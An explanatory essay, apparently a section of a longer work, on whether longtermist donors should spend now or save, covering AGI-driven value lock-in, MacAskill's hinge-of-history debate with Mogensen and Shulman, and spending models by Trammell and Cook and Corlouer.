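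Some arrangements have lasted for centuries, though rarely through design alone. MacAskill's best example is the American Constitution. He thinks the founders' liberal values have survived for about 250 years in a modified but recognisable form, and could last far longer if the United States leads in AI and builds them into institutions that machines enforce. The founders designed the Constitution to last, but later generations also had to keep choosing it, and they changed it. If AI now makes its values permanent, that will be luck for the founders, who could not have planned for it. Their time may therefore have been pivotal in a way they could not have known.

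Religions have lasted longer than constitutions, partly because each generation can copy the same scripture. But each generation also reinterprets it, and new technology can change which interpretation spreads, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Rulers who tried to settle such questions by force had mixed results. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. These cases suggest that it is easier to destroy a set of values permanently than to keep one in place.

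Most empires have not lasted as their rulers intended. The Aztec empire survived for about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. China's imperial system lasted much longer, but it outlived its founding dynasty because later rulers chose to adopt it.

History therefore contains no example of lock-in on the scale these writers have in mind. An institution with an even chance of lasting 2,000 years has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of collapsing each year, if that chance stays constant. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.4 million, which is 500 times lower. Past institutions had to rely on people who died, disagreed and could change their minds, so their record doesn't show that machines could not keep an institution going that long. But without a historical example, the case for permanence rests almost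 entirely on theory.

### From ten years in power to a million

A regime could become that secure gradually. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then uses those 20 years to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

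Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years and the same chance in each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before. After 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, it has a one in six chance of still being in power, and that chance continues to fall towards zero. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has an 81% chance of lasting for ever. Even in the first case, its founders would have an extraordinary effect on the future. But both cases assume that the yearly risk at least roughly halves from one period to the next, which most governments in history have not managed.

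MacAskill argues that rulers would try to make their power permanent, because people in power have always wanted to keep it and those who expected to live indefinitely would have more to gain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that people would need a more stable society just to be safe for the rest of their own lives. Once they had built one, making it last much longer might take little extra effort.

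### Whether the outcome is open, and to whom

Permanence would matter less if every possible winner would eventually create much the same world. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is feasible, and it acknowledges that the outcome may not depend much on what happens early. Perhaps most people would reach similar views about what is good after long enough reflection, or almost nobody would build an institution that they could not later change.

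MacAskill and Assadi consider an economic argument that future people will converge on doing good. People get less and less satisfaction from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but this may not be true of what they spend on moral goals. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goals. They will spend the first 1,000 on themselves and the rest on moral goals. If they have a million, they will spend 99.9% of it on moral goals, even though they care about those goals only slightly.

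MacAskill and Assadi reply that those goals might be mistaken, and the fortune might pay for endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as many people's desire to be the richest. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change. These replies make it hard to believe that every winner would create the same world, though they don't show how much the results would differ.

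If the outcome is open, people today could try to delay lock-in or improve it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international limits on AI development, treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that the whole case "stands or falls" with how convincing the concrete actions are, and admits that the ones he lists "aren't deeply vetted".

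His most immediate example is the character of AI systems. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, he said that the way companies design this character now may set precedents for superintelligence. Only a few people at each of a handful of companies make these decisions. Those people may be highly influential by his definition, but a donor is influential in this way only if money can change their decisions.

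Events before a lock-in can matter as much as the lock-in itself. In a footnote to his 2022 chapter, MacAskill accepts that an earlier time could be very influential if people living then could shape the values of those alive when the lock-in happens. How far back this influence extends depends on how quickly such effects fade. If a change in public values loses 2% of its strength each year, two-thirds of it is left after 20 years but less than 2% after 200. At that rate, a lock-in in the 2040s would make the present important, while one in the 2220s would mostly raise the influence of people not yet born.

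### Why MacAskill now expects it sooner

If there is the same chance every year of entering a stable state, lock-in is almost certain eventually, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, but it could still be thousands of years away. The claim that lock-in could happen soon depends on forecasts of AGI. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasters on the website Metaculus who gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045.

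His view on this has changed. In the 2022 chapter, he treated the low prior as a reason to reject Bostrom's account, because a theory which implies that we are among the most influential people ever is as hard to believe as that claim itself. He also argued that people had no reason to trust their reasoning about such questions. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had since been comparing two ways of making predictions. One is to assume that the present is a typical time and that broad trends will continue. The other is to start from a detailed understanding of what is causing change. He thought the second had done better on the coronavirus, the date of a vaccine, solar power and AI.

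He also thought the evidence about AI had improved greatly. Models were doing well on tests of AI research, and human-level AI within three to five years had become a serious possibility. Investment in AI was also growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. He admitted that his comparison was informal and that superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, do not share many of his views.

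He therefore changed his views most on how far to trust detailed arguments about new technology and on when AGI will arrive. The arithmetic behind his prior is the same, so he still needs a reason to expect influence to be concentrated early in history, and an approaching lock-in would be one. The successful predictions he lists came true within a few years. They are some evidence about when AGI might arrive, but they did not test whether anything can last for a million years.

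In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Suppose the future will turn out either very good or worthless, with even odds. Removing a third of the variance is like learning enough by 2100 to move the odds of a very good future to either 79% or 21%. The expected reductions from all centuries cannot total more than 100%, so if he is right, at most one later century can be expected to settle more than this one. That would make the present century highly pivotal, though the estimate is his own judgement and does not measure how much of the outcome an extra donation could change.

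## Comparing our influence with that of later people

A donor deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare the present only with the times when their successors could spend the money. Gregory Lewis therefore objected, in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, that the distant past and the far future are irrelevant to the decision. MacAskill accepts the point and considers the narrower hypothesis that people today are among the very most influential of the billions, or hundreds of billions, who will live in the next 1,000 years or so.

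He still thinks the past is useful evidence. For example, if the founding of the world religions was an influential moment, the founding of future ideologies may be one too. He also warns against being certain that a fund can't last more than 1,000 years. One that did might come to own a significant share of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of that could be worth a lot.

MacAskill argues that even if the present is enormously influential, it still matters whether the restricted hypothesis is true. One reason is that Bostrom's account of superintelligence implies this stronger claim. The other is that if some later time is even more influential, a longtermist should try to save resources for it. Suppose a unit of resources does 100 units of good today and would do 150 in 2080. A donor who expects more than two-thirds of a saved unit to survive until then should save it, however influential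 the present is. If only half would survive, the donor should spend it now, even though 2080 is more influential.

### What a better-informed successor is worth

MacAskill suggests thinking of later people, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines for turning resources into good outcomes. In his example, a donor today has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a unit of resources and a later person would have an 80% chance, so it is worth giving up to 0.2 units of value to pass the unit on.

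If value is proportional to resources, a quarter of the unit could be lost before later people use it, because an 80% chance of using the remaining three-quarters well is worth 0.6 of a unit used well.

The same method works when the opportunities may change. If the donor's best option is worth 1, and a later person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the unit is worth 1.25 on average if the later person spends it. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65, and the donor should spend the unit now.

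Knowledge matters more if mistakes do harm, as MacAskill thinks even our best-intended efforts may. If the right use is worth 1 and the wrong use −1, the expected value is 0.2 for the donor today and 0.6 for the later person. The donor should then pass the unit on even if they expect almost two-thirds of it to be lost.

MacAskill argues that this reasoning does not imply that every generation should save, because knowledge will not keep improving at the same pace and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence. Suppose the chance of choosing well rises from 60% to 80% over 50 years, then to 85% over the next 50, then to 87%. The first wait raises the expected value by a third, the second by 6% and the third by 2%. A saver who expects to lose 10% of a fund's value every 50 years should wait once and then spend. MacAskill adds that the growth of understanding may already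 have been slowing for 50 years. If so, past gains are a weaker guide to how much understanding will improve over the next century.

### The trend since 1600

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge of history hypothesis does not depend on a low prior. He argues that people comparable to us have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have improved. Both should continue to improve, so the people we could pass resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

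MacAskill starts with a well-educated European in 1600. This person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They did not know that an asteroid or supervolcano could end human history, and could have done nothing about it if they had. They also thought that slavery was natural and that women and people of other races and religions had lower moral standing. MacAskill concludes that we should want this person to pass their money to us instead of trying to do good with it directly.

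MacAskill admits that 1920 and 1970 are harder cases, because people could by then have known about some of the risks from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and came to agree that humans were changing the climate only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which studies how to value bringing more people into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Without that field, MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone would have reliably put existential risk ahead of other causes.

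Nobody yet knows how big a disaster it would take to kill everyone, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one, or how to make good forecasts more than a few years ahead. Philosophers also have no good theory of how to value a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Answers to any of these questions could change what a donor should fund.

Mogensen objects that MacAskill mostly compares the present with earlier times, and says little to show that those times were more influential than still earlier ones. The second comparison matters because if influence had risen steadily, every generation would have been the most influential so far, and it would be unsurprising that ours is too. If influence did not rise steadily, MacAskill's own argument about priors makes it improbable that we are more influential than everyone before us.

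The late eighteenth century may be an exception to a steady rise in influence. A commenter on the 2023 forum announcement of Mogensen's reply points out that far fewer people were alive around 1780, and that they could have predicted the huge effects of printing, industry and democracy. The commenter still leans towards thinking the present is more influential. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* also allows that some of the founders of the United States may have understood how important their time was. John Adams expected American institutions to last "for thousands of years" and thought it vital that they begin well.

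### Whether ignorance lowers influence

MacAskill defines a person's influence as the expected good they can do, calculated with our probabilities rather than theirs. Mogensen points out that this does not fit the argument about 1600. We know things about the options people had then that they did not, so by our probabilities some of those options may have been extremely valuable, even if nobody at the time could tell. People's ignorance and mistaken moral views made them less likely to choose the best option but did not reduce its value.

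Who counts as more influential can depend on whether we measure what people could do or what they would be likely to do. Suppose a donor in 1600 can choose from 100 projects, one of which would do 50 units of good and the rest none, but can't tell which is the good one. Choosing at random gives an expected 0.5 units. A donor today has a best option worth 10 units and a 60% chance of finding it, which gives an expected 6. The donor in 1600 is five times as influential by the first measure, but the donor today is 12 times as influential by the second.

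Mogensen's possible solution is to imagine that past people had tried to do the most good, use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and use ours to judge how good that choice was. This approach suits a donor's decision, because whoever receives the money will choose how to use it.

The result still depends on what we assume about earlier longtermists. In the comments on the 2019 post, Carl Shulman observed that there was no longtermist movement in earlier centuries, so we have to invent one and decide what its members know. He thought that a longtermist in 1600 should have invested mostly in building a movement, but also supported the growth of science. MacAskill doubted that anyone in 1600 could have known that science was a good way to influence the distant future. One reply was that a small group believed in scientific progress then, just as a small group believes in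 longtermism now.

A further difficulty is that we judge past choices by our own morality. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* raises the possibility that moral progress is only moral fashion, and that societies closer to ours seem better because they think more like us. If values simply drift, people in 1600 look worse by our standards than people in 1970, but people in 2400 will also look worse than people today. The apparent improvement would then reverse after the present, which would give us a reason to spend the money ourselves.

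In the 2019 post, MacAskill accepted that this part of his argument depends on what makes moral claims true. If right and wrong depend only on each person's own values, a Victorian had good reason to act on Victorian values at once, or to leave money to a foundation that shared them. He is more sympathetic to the view that people can discover moral truths. He mentions, as evidence of progress, questions that philosophers have only recently begun to study in depth, such as how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. This is better evidence than the spread of attitudes we happen to share, because people with very different values can agree that such questions need answers. The growth of scientific knowledge is even less controversial, but it helps a donor only if later people use it for ends the donor would support.

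### Whether changing values is spending or investment

The inductive argument concerns the good that people can do by spending directly, so it also depends on what counts as investment. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet in a footnote about 1600, he says that people then may have had one unusually good opportunity, to shape lasting values, for example through religious institutions. Mogensen infers that he counts this as direct spending. These classifications are not strictly inconsistent, since someone could persuade people to abolish judicial torture without making them impartial altruists. But Mogensen sees no reason to classify the two activities differently. He also asks how to classify spending money, rather than time, on recruiting altruists, and how to classify making existing altruists more powerful.

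Mogensen rejects defining investment as using resources for the distant future instead of an immediate benefit. Under that definition, nearly everything a longtermist wants to do would count as investment, including preventing extinction, so the question of whether longtermists should invest would be trivial. A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* had made a similar point, calling reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies", since it leaves every other problem to later people.

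Another commenter proposed that an action counts as passing resources on if it affects the future mainly through people who live at the most influential times, and as direct work if it affects later generations more generally. This is clearer, but many actions do both. MacAskill said in the same discussion that spreading a religion is usually a mixture of the two, but closer to passing resources on. If he is right, the comparison leaves out spreading a religion, the most powerful opportunity open to people in 1600. Some of the apparent rise in influence since then may come from how he classifies actions.

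### When spending and investing improve together

Mogensen's last criticism is that MacAskill only compares how much good people can do by spending at different times, while a donor needs to know how much more good they can do by spending than by investing. People in 1600 were probably worse at doing good in either way. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if both abilities improve together.

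| Time | Good from spending a unit | Good from investing it | Advantage of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1920 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1970 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Today | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Investing has no advantage at any of these times, including today. Someone who looked only at the tenfold rise in the good from spending would still decide to wait, because they would expect the rise to continue.

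The example works only if savers expect large losses. A unit saved in 1970 and spent today would do 10 units of good if all of it survived. For investing in 1970 to be worth only 6 units, savers must have expected at most 60% of it to survive. If savings keep their value and later people can do more good with them, investing is better than spending, and the trend does favour waiting. Mogensen's example shows that the inductive argument also needs a premise about how much of people's savings will reach their successors and be used as intended.

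### Opportunities that disappear

Influence can also fall as people solve problems. MacAskill calls smallpox eradication an extraordinarily cost-effective opportunity of the 1970s, but doubts that donors could have identified such successes in advance. Shulman, by contrast, uses the example to argue that earlier donors had better opportunities, since smallpox is now gone and donors today must choose among less effective health projects in a more crowded field. Some people did pay for eradication, so at least some people recognized the opportunity.

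Crowding could have a large effect. Shulman argued that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does far more good per person than making an established field 1% larger. If each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of good, an extra dollar does only a hundredth as much once the budget has grown a hundredfold. Raising the chance of choosing well from 60% to 80% would offset very little of that loss.

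MacAskill answered that there will probably be more new fields to found in the future. He thought the best time to act would be when people know a lot but few care about the distant future. He also accepted that the small number of longtermists today, which he had left out of his list, is a fairly good reason to think the present is influential. If longtermism becomes popular, later donors may find that others have already paid for the best projects, but if it dies out, anyone who has kept a fund for longtermist causes could do an unusual amount of good.

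Some opportunities may disappear for good. In a passage from *The Abolition of Man* quoted in the 2019 post, C. S. Lewis wrote that every generation has power over its successors, and that a generation able to design its descendants would leave them weaker, however wonderful their machines. If values become locked in, later people may know far more than we do but be able to change less, and people could not foresee this from a long rise in knowledge beforehand.

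### Where the record points

The evidence for rising influence is strongest for the period between 1600 and the twentieth century and much weaker for recent decades. MacAskill claimed that a longtermist a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman replied that Alan Turing and other founders of computer science had discussed the risk of AI causing a global disaster, and that many scientists who worried about nuclear weapons also worried about germ warfare. Another commenter noted that scientists discussed engineered pathogens at a conference in 1975. MacAskill then conceded that his claim was too strong and "probably just wrong", though he was unsure how likely he would have been to focus on AI in the 1950s. Futurists in the late 1980s, for example, had concentrated on nanotechnology.

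Shulman found it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work directly on existential risk. Whether he is right depends on whether crowding has reduced a donor's influence more than better knowledge has increased it. If the relevant fields have a hundred times as much money as they had in 1960, and extra money loses value as in the example above, a donor today with a 60% chance of choosing well has more influence only if a donor in 1960 had less than a 0.6% chance. That seems too low, since many scientists had already noticed the main dangers. But funding may have grown by more or less than this, and some of today's best projects may not have existed then. The record therefore supports a rise in influence up to the middle of the twentieth century, but no clear direction since.

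Even if influence has fallen since 1960, that alone would not favour spending now. Shulman thought building a movement in 1960 would have been better still, so the returns to spending and to investing may have fallen together. MacAskill added that influence could fall for a while and later rise again, in which case someone able to save for long enough might do better to wait.

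## Calculating whether to spend now or save

By MacAskill's figures, money invested for 200 years would grow 17,000-fold at a 5% return, or sevenfold as a share of the world economy. These figures strongly favor saving, but they assume that the money survives and can still be used for its purpose. If there is a 2% chance each year that this stops being true, the savings have less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. The expected gain then falls from 17,000-fold to about 300-fold, and the expected share of the world economy shrinks by about seven-eighths instead of growing sevenfold.

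### A break-even test

Suppose that returns are linear, meaning that twice as much money does twice as much good. This is a reasonable assumption for a donor whose gift is small compared with what everyone else spends on the same cause. Let r be the yearly return after inflation, h the yearly chance that the savings are lost or become useless, and T the number of years they wait. A unit saved today then provides, on average, (1 + r)^T × (1 − h)^T usable units later. The donor should spend now if

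influence now / influence after T years > (1 + r)^T × (1 − h)^T

Later influence here means influence if the savings survive and are still useful, so the risk of extinction counts only in h.

With a 5% yearly return and a 2% yearly chance of loss, a unit saved for 50 years has a 36% chance of surviving, and if it survives it grows to 11.5 units. Its expected value is about 4.2 units, so spending now is justified only if the present is more than about 4.2 times as influential as the time 50 years from now. The table changes one input at a time.

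| Change to the example | Usable units per unit saved |
|---|---|
| None (5% return, 2% yearly loss, 50 years) | 4.2 |
| Return of 3% | 1.6 |
| Return of 7% | 10.7 |
| Yearly loss of 0.5% | 8.9 |
| Yearly loss of 5% | 0.9 |
| Wait of 10 years | 1.3 |
| Wait of 200 years | 300 |
| Cost of doing good rises by 2% a year | 1.6 |

The last row allows for economic growth. Much of what longtermists fund is people's time, and wages tend to rise with the economy. If the same work costs 2% more each year, the present needs to be only 1.6 times as influential for spending now to be better. If a donor has already counted rising costs as a fall in influence, this adjustment would count them twice.

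Much also depends on the return from investing. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (Hoeijmakers 2020) gives two of the reasons an investor can earn 5% a year. Most people prefer to have things sooner, so they pay others to wait, and investors demand extra for taking risks. A donor who is neither impatient nor worried about risk can collect both payments.

Now suppose that a decisive event, such as a lock-in, has a 50% chance of happening within ten years and would make any remaining savings useless. A unit saved for ten years at 5% grows to 1.63 units but has only a 50% chance of being useful, so it is worth about 0.81 units. The donor should therefore spend now, unless influence will be higher after the ten years. Saving and spending are equally good if the chance of the event is 39%, or 25% if savings also face a 2% yearly chance of loss from other causes.

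This example assumes the event comes without warning. Suppose instead that if it happens, there is a 50% chance of a warning halfway through the decade, and that money spent in a hurry does half as much good. The chance of a warning raises the value of saving by about 0.16, to 0.97. Saving is still slightly worse than spending now, but someone who expected a clearer warning, or better uses for emergency money, could reasonably keep a reserve.

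A donor can also apply the test one year at a time. With a 5% return and a 2% chance of loss, waiting another year is worthwhile unless influence falls by more than about 2.8%. However, this test compares only one year with the next. If influence falls faster than that for a decade and then rises to a much higher peak, a donor using it would spend everything before the peak.

### What can go wrong with savings

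The yearly chance of loss combines several dangers. Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century is about 0.2% a year. A government might also expropriate the money by seizing it or taxing it away, and later trustees might stop sharing the founders' aims, which longtermists call value drift. If we assume, for illustration, a yearly chance of 0.5% for expropriation and 1.3% for value drift, the total is about 2%. Over 50 years, these rates give about a 9% chance of an existential catastrophe, 22% of expropriation and 48% of value drift.

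Value drift is the largest of the three in this example, and removing it would raise the value of saving for 50 years from 4.2 to about 8. But if trustees with different aims would still do half as much good with the money, saving is worth about 6 even with drift.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also use 2% a year, but for the slightly different risk that a disaster not caused by advanced AI makes work on AI safety useless. They are 90% confident that the right figure is between 0.5% and 5%. In the 50-year example, that much uncertainty about this one input is enough to reverse the decision.

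Savings can disappear. Their paper put the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the paper came out. A fund that holds shares in thousands of companies is much safer from this kind of loss, but it is still exposed to war, taxation and changes in the law.

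Political risk may also grow with the fund. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, quotes a fear from 1961 that trusts that invest for long enough could "amount to all the total value of the world". A government that ignores a trust worth a million dollars may not ignore it once it has grown 17,000-fold. The chance of loss would then rise over time, and assuming a constant rate of loss based on small funds would make very long waits look too attractive.

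### How much to spend each year

If every dollar spent at a given time does the same amount of good, a donor does the most good by either spending everything now or saving everything. Large funders are rarely in that position, because they pay for the best projects first and each further dollar does less good. Suppose the good done by spending an amount is proportional to its square root, and a funder can spend either now or in 50 years, with the same 5% return and 2% yearly chance of losing everything. If the two times are equally influential, the funder does the most good by spending about 40% now and saving the rest. If the present is twice as influential, the best share to spend now is 72%.

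Trammell's model of philanthropy allows the funder to spend continuously over an unlimited future. If the funder spends at a rate x, the good done at that moment is

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln(x) if γ = 1

The number γ measures how fast returns diminish. Doubling the amount spent halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The funder starts with a fixed budget, earns interest at rate r and discounts later good at rate δ. A funder who cares equally about all times would set δ to the yearly chance that savings become useless. The best share of the remaining budget to spend each year is then

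α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

This equals r + (δ − r)/γ, so if the discount rate equals the interest rate, the funder should spend exactly the interest. If the discount rate is lower, the funder should spend less than the interest and let the fund grow, and if it is higher, the funder should spend more and run the fund down. The table shows the best share to spend at 5% interest.

| Discount rate δ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
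|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No best share | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2% | No best share | 2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |

In two of the cases, no share is best because spending more slowly is always better, yet never spending at all is the worst option. Trammell shows that this happens whenever δ is no greater than r(1 − γ). This is an old problem for savers who think they have unlimited time, because they never have a reason to stop waiting if another year always improves the result.

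Influence is constant in this version of the model, but the funder can account for a steady change by adjusting the discount rate, δ. If influence falls by 3% a year, later spending does less good, so the funder adds three percentage points to δ. The risk of a decisive event that would make savings useless also raises δ. A 50% chance of such an event within ten years is equivalent to about 7% a year. Adding a 2% annual chance of other losses makes δ about 9%. If γ is 1, the funder should spend 9% of the remaining budget each year. A small donor facing the same risk but with linear returns should spend everything at once.

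### Patient givers among impatient ones

Trammell's main contribution is to ask what happens when two funders, rather than one, support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. The patient funder cares about the total that everyone spends at each time. If the impatient funder is spending heavily now, an extra dollar now does little, so the patient funder saves it for when the impatient funder's money has run out. In the simplest equilibrium, the patient funder spends nothing until then.

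In Trammell's equilibrium, the patient funder can wait decades before spending anything. Suppose γ is 1, the impatient funder has a discount rate of 6% and the patient one 2%, and the patient funder starts with a tenth of the money. The patient funder then saves everything for about 45 years. If it were the only funder, it would spend 2% of its budget each year from the start.

If both funders had to commit to their plans at the outset, the wait would be about 55 years. It is shorter when they can respond to each other, because the impatient funder spends even faster knowing that the patient one will pay for the later years. Both could do better by making a deal, and Trammell shows that any achievable outcome they both prefer can also be an equilibrium, so a strict division between early and late spending is not the only possible result.

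Donors seem to differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism community in which 44% of 377 respondents said they gave no preference to the present as such, while 10% reported discount rates of at least 5% a year. But the model takes each funder's discount rate as given. If the impatient funder has a high rate because they correctly believe a decisive event is likely soon, the patient funder's low rate is a mistake, and waiting 45 years would be a disaster.

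The law can also prevent a funder from waiting. American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 7% and pays out 5% grows about 26-fold in 200 years, whereas without the payments it would grow about 750,000-fold. The payments do good when they are made, but they force a foundation to spend sooner than it might want to.

Trammell measures this cost as the share of its budget a funder would give up to be free of the rule. By his formulas, a lone funder with γ equal to 1 and a best rate of 2% would give up about 44% of its budget to avoid having to spend 5%. The cost is greater when impatient funders control most of the money for the cause. It approaches the patient funder's entire budget as that funder's share of the total shrinks towards zero, because the rule stops its money from lasting into the distant years when it would have been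 most valuable.

Others want stricter rules. In *Pay It Forward?*, Galle (2016) criticises American law for encouraging philanthropic institutions to build up about $1 trillion while they spend only a tiny fraction each year and urgent needs go unmet. In 2021, two senators introduced a bill to impose payout requirements on donor-advised funds, accounts where donors set money aside for later giving. These accounts then held almost $150 billion. A donor who plans to save for a century has to allow for the chance that such a rule will pass.

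### Models that favour haste

Cook and Corlouer's model has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. The funder can spend on research, which produces knowledge about making AI safe, or on influence over AI developers. Knowledge and influence build up over time, and the chance of success depends on how much of each exists when AGI arrives. Any money left after that has no value in the model.

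They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The table gives the average recommended rates for 2022 to 2030, by the year in which AGI has an even chance of having arrived and by how hard AGI is to make safe. It shows a range where the paper gives more than one figure for a case.

| Difficulty of success | Even chance by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
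|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, but slower if it is far off. This is because the first improvements in preparation do little for the chance of success, further ones help a lot, and later ones do little again. When the problem is hard and there is plenty of time, a funder may do best to save until there is enough money to reach the stage where improvements help a lot.

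These rates are higher than Trammell's formula would give. With γ equal to 1 and Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount rate, the formula gives spending of roughly 11% a year from 2022 if there is an even chance of AGI by 2030, 6% if by 2040, and 4.5% if by 2050. Part of the difference probably comes from their assumption that influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. They expect a unit of influence to eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015, and existing influence to lose half its strength in under three years.

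How much the best spending schedule helps depends on the problem, when AGI is likely to arrive, and the alternative schedule. The best schedule improved the result by 39% over spending 4% a year forever for a medium problem with AGI likely by 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with AGI likely by 2050. The improvement was usually between 5% and 15% over spending just enough to keep the fund at a constant size.

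The model's inputs are also rough. There are about 40, and Cook, who chose their values, says he thought about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". He assumes that doubling yearly spending on research makes the stock of research grow only 23% faster. He also assumes that the community's capital is growing by 20% a year and that this rate will fall to 8.5% over the following decade.

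The 20% is doubtful as a return on saving because it measures growth in the whole movement's wealth, including money from new donors. If those donors would have come anyway, a dollar saved earns only the market return, and their money makes later dollars less valuable. When Cook and Corlouer lowered the growth rate to 10% or 5%, the best rate of spending fell, although both points would seem to favour spending sooner. It still stayed above what funders were doing. One reason for the fall may be that a funder who expects to be much richer later can afford to spend more now. Cook and Corlouer also tried modelling new donors separately and doubted that it would change their advice much.

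They think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats other people's research. If universities and companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's timing hardly matters. The model also leaves out the option of delaying AGI, and the method for finding the best spending schedule sometimes fails to find it.

In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought a 2% discount rate far too high for existential risks other than AI. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster within a century would be about 87%, whereas Ord's estimates for those risks come to about one in 15. A lower rate would favour slower spending. Another reader noted that the heaviest spending in the results came after the most likely date for AGI, and asked whether this counted against the model. Spending heavily after that date can still make sense, because AGI could arrive much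 later and funders expected to have more money by then.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model that leads to the same general advice. In this model, all AI safety donors act together and choose how much to spend each decade for the next two centuries. Unlike Cook and Corlouer's funder, they can use money left over after AGI for other good purposes, and the value of that money is the logarithm of the amount. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and under some conditions the donors should spend everything by a certain date. When leftover money has value, they should spend a smaller share each decade, but they should still spend faster if they expect AGI sooner.

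Both models therefore support spending quickly only to the extent that AGI is close and would be decisive. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Forecasts of earlier dates have since become more common, which makes the higher rates in Cook and Corlouer's table more relevant. For existential risk as a whole, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing it changes over time. Donors are left to guess the most important input, the change in influence.

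### Patient and urgent longtermists

According to 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, patient longtermists think today's threats are no more pressing than those of later times, and that the crucial moment to act probably lies in the future. They think the main task now is to prepare for that moment by saving money, building a lasting movement, gaining useful skills and working out which problems matter most. Urgent longtermists think the present offers an unusual chance to affect the long-run future, so they want to spend mostly on present dangers such as advanced AI.

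Few people favor only spending or only saving. Patient longtermists still want to spend something on present problems, partly because a movement that never does anything is unlikely to attract or keep supporters. In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, Tristan Cook suggests calling longtermists patient only if they think the community currently spends faster than it should. By this definition, a large foundation that keeps most of its money invested is not necessarily patient, since nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't spend everything this year. The definition also suits small donors, who can't set the community's overall rate but can push it up or down.

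In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects to waiting even if no decisive event is near. Suppose a donor could give $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. If waiting a century were better for them, the recipients could invest the money themselves. If they would rather spend it, the donor has no obvious reason to overrule them. One reply is that people may care too little about their distant descendants, so a donor who cares about every generation should be more patient than the recipients. Bouchard's objection is weaker for existential risk, because many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot choose between money now and money later.

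Bouchard also argues that waiting is better only if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good, which matches the break-even test. With a 5% return and a 2% yearly loss, saving is worse than spending now if costs rise by more than about 2.9% a year and the opportunities are otherwise equally good.

Trammell's research led Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, to launch the Patient Philanthropy Fund in late 2021 with $1 million from its first supporters (Hoeijmakers, 2021, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). The fund holds shares from around the world until an exceptional opportunity to give arises, which could take centuries. Trammell sits on the committee that manages it.

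Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) advertised the chance to multiply a gift by 750,000, the result of a 7% annual return over 200 years. A 2% yearly chance of losing everything would reduce the expected multiple to about 13,000. By 2024 the fund held about $2.6 million, including a 30% gain on its investments, and had found no opportunity that called for a large grant.

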